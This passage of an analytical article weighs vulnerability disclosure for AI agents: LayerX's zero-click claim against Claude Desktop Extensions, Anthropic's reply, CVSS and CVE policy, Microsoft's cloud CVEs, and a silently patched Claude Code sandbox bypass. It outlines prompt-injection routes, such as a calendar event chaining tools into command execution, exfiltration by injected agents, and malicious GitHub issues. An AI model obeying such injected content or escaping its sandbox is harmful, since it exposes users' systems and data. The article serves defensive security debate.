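CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) quotes Roy Paz of LayerX, who compared Claude with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Paz said those products needed the user's permission to go beyond an explicit instruction, while Claude could connect one tool to another without it. He thought a proper fix would take weeks and require a full redesign.

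#### Anthropic's case

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic told LayerX the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic described the extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and give permissions to. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised people to be as careful with extensions as with any other third-party software.

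The company told CSO Online that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. It also said that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that it was working on the problem.

#### Who was right

"Zero-click" overstates the attack unless the description also mentions the user's request. LayerX writes that the attack "requires no user interaction", but its demonstration begins with the user typing to Claude. This is a version B attack, and the request had to give Claude some permission to act. LayerX reports one wording that worked and calls the attack reliable, but doesn't say how many runs it did, so it's hard to tell whether a plain question about the day's meetings would have been enough.

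Monachus Solutions' *Claude Desktop Extensions Zero-Click RCE* (2026) gives a CVSS 3.1 vector with no user interaction. Changing user interaction to Required would lower the score only to 9.6, which is still Critical.

The argument about configuration matters more, and each side can cite a different rule. Under the CVSS configuration rule, an assessor would score the flaw as if the user had installed both extensions and turned off the prompts. Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* quotes Michael Bell of Suzu Labs, who said the score of 10 "needs context" because the attack requires a particular combination of extensions. That context helps a company judge its own risk, but it isn't a reason to lower the base score.

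Configuration matters much more in deciding whether something is a vulnerability at all. The CVE Program advises against counting a well-documented, non-default change by an authorised user as a vulnerability, but advises counting default settings that have surprising effects on security. Anthropic's position is therefore strong if Claude normally asks before running a command and the user has switched that off after a clear warning, while LayerX's is strong if a new installation behaves as Paz described. The published statements don't establish which is the case, but anyone could test it with a fresh installation.

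Even on Anthropic's account, a user who permits each tool has not clearly permitted the combination. Someone who lets Claude read a calendar and run commands probably hasn't realized that this could let anyone who can add a calendar event run commands too. Roy Ben Alta of Oakie.ai told CSO Online that complaints about Anthropic declining to fix the flaw missed the point, but he still thought Anthropic should improve the boundaries between permissions. Rock Lambros of RockCyber noted that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, which makes it harder to argue that agents inherently work this way.

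### CVEs for flaws that customers can't patch

When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once and has nothing to install. For years the company saw little reason to issue a CVE in such cases. In *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022), Microsoft explained that it assigned CVEs to cloud flaws only when customers or the industry needed to act. The CVE rules had allowed this practice since 2019. Microsoft preferred to notify affected customers directly, partly to keep sensitive details from spreading before those customers could respond.

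Critics thought this hid too much. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft* quotes Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, who accused Microsoft of deciding to "silently patch" a flaw in its Azure cloud service while playing down the risk.

In June 2024, Microsoft replaced its earlier policy with a promise to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. MSRC linked the change to new CVE rules, which recommend publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if someone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Google Cloud later adopted the same practice, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

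In its CVE entry for SearchLeak, Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the CVE to "provide further transparency". Microsoft's promise to disclose flaws covers only critical ones, so customers may never hear of an attack that it rates Important rather than Critical because the attack requires a click.

#### The case against publishing

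Publishing a record takes up the time of customers and outside analysts. MSRC acknowledges that some customers don't want to deal with records that require no action from them, and it added a filter to hide them. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* reports that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would add its own analysis only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Every extra record competes for analysts' time, although NIST's database still scored SearchLeak two months later.

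A vendor can also give a customer more detail in a direct notice than in a CVE record. If the vendor knows that an attacker read one company's files, that company needs to know which files, and a one-sentence public record won't include that.

#### The case for publishing

The vendor may not know whom to notify directly, because a hijacked agent's actions can look like the user's own in the logs. All customers can at least learn from a public record that the attack was possible.

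Customers can also take useful steps when they can't install a patch. Security Point Break (2026) argues this about eight CVEs that Microsoft published for its cloud services in May 2026, none of which were known to have been exploited. Microsoft had repaired the services, but customers still controlled their own settings and how much data the next flaw could expose. After SearchLeak, for instance, a company might reasonably remove Copilot's access to old files or stop sending password-reset links to mailboxes that Copilot can search.

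Public records also let outsiders check a vendor's ratings. They show, for example, that Microsoft often rates one-click Copilot attacks Critical despite its published rule.

The filter removes most of the objection about customers' time, so publishing seems worthwhile. The records would be much more useful with more detail. The CVE Program recommends enough detail to distinguish a flaw from similar ones, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak have the same title and nearly the same description. Neither description gives the dates when customers were exposed, which a security team would need to search its logs. Adding those dates, the data an attacker could reach and what the victim had to do, if anything, would take a few sentences and would help attackers little once the flaw is fixed.

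### Silent fixes to software that customers run themselves

The case for a public record is much stronger when customers control which version they use. Many projects pin an automated tool to one version so that an update can't break their work, but they then miss security fixes until someone changes the version. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version of an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that vulnerability scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE.

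Guan and Anthropic disagreed about this again in May 2026, over a flaw in the sandbox that limits which sites Claude Code can contact. The flaw could have helped an injected agent exfiltrate data, though it wasn't itself a prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan objected that the flaw had no CVE and that the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw and that the fix had appeared in a public code repository on 27 March. Anthropic released the fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report.

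Anthropic's dates are good evidence against any suggestion that it took Guan's discovery without credit, but they don't resolve the complaint about users. Someone running an older version would have had to read the code changes in a separate library and recognise one of them as a security fix.

The CVE Program's rules forbid rejecting a flaw solely because it involves AI, and they recommend assigning a CVE when a careful review leaves the matter unclear. A vendor can still argue that prompt injection doesn't belong in the CVE system, because the rules advise against counting ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation as vulnerabilities, and a model's tendency to refuse injected instructions fits that description fairly well. But Guan's reports were also about agents that held credentials they didn't need, which a vendor can fix.

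A researcher doesn't need the vendor's agreement to get a CVE. Under the current rules, a vendor authorised to issue CVEs usually gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, it must have someone else assign the CVE.

*Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became an authorised issuer of CVE identifiers on 28 July 2026. The following month, researchers presented new attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which could begin with a single malicious GitHub issue. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned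 CVE-2026-54316. Projects that had pinned an old version could then scan for that identifier.
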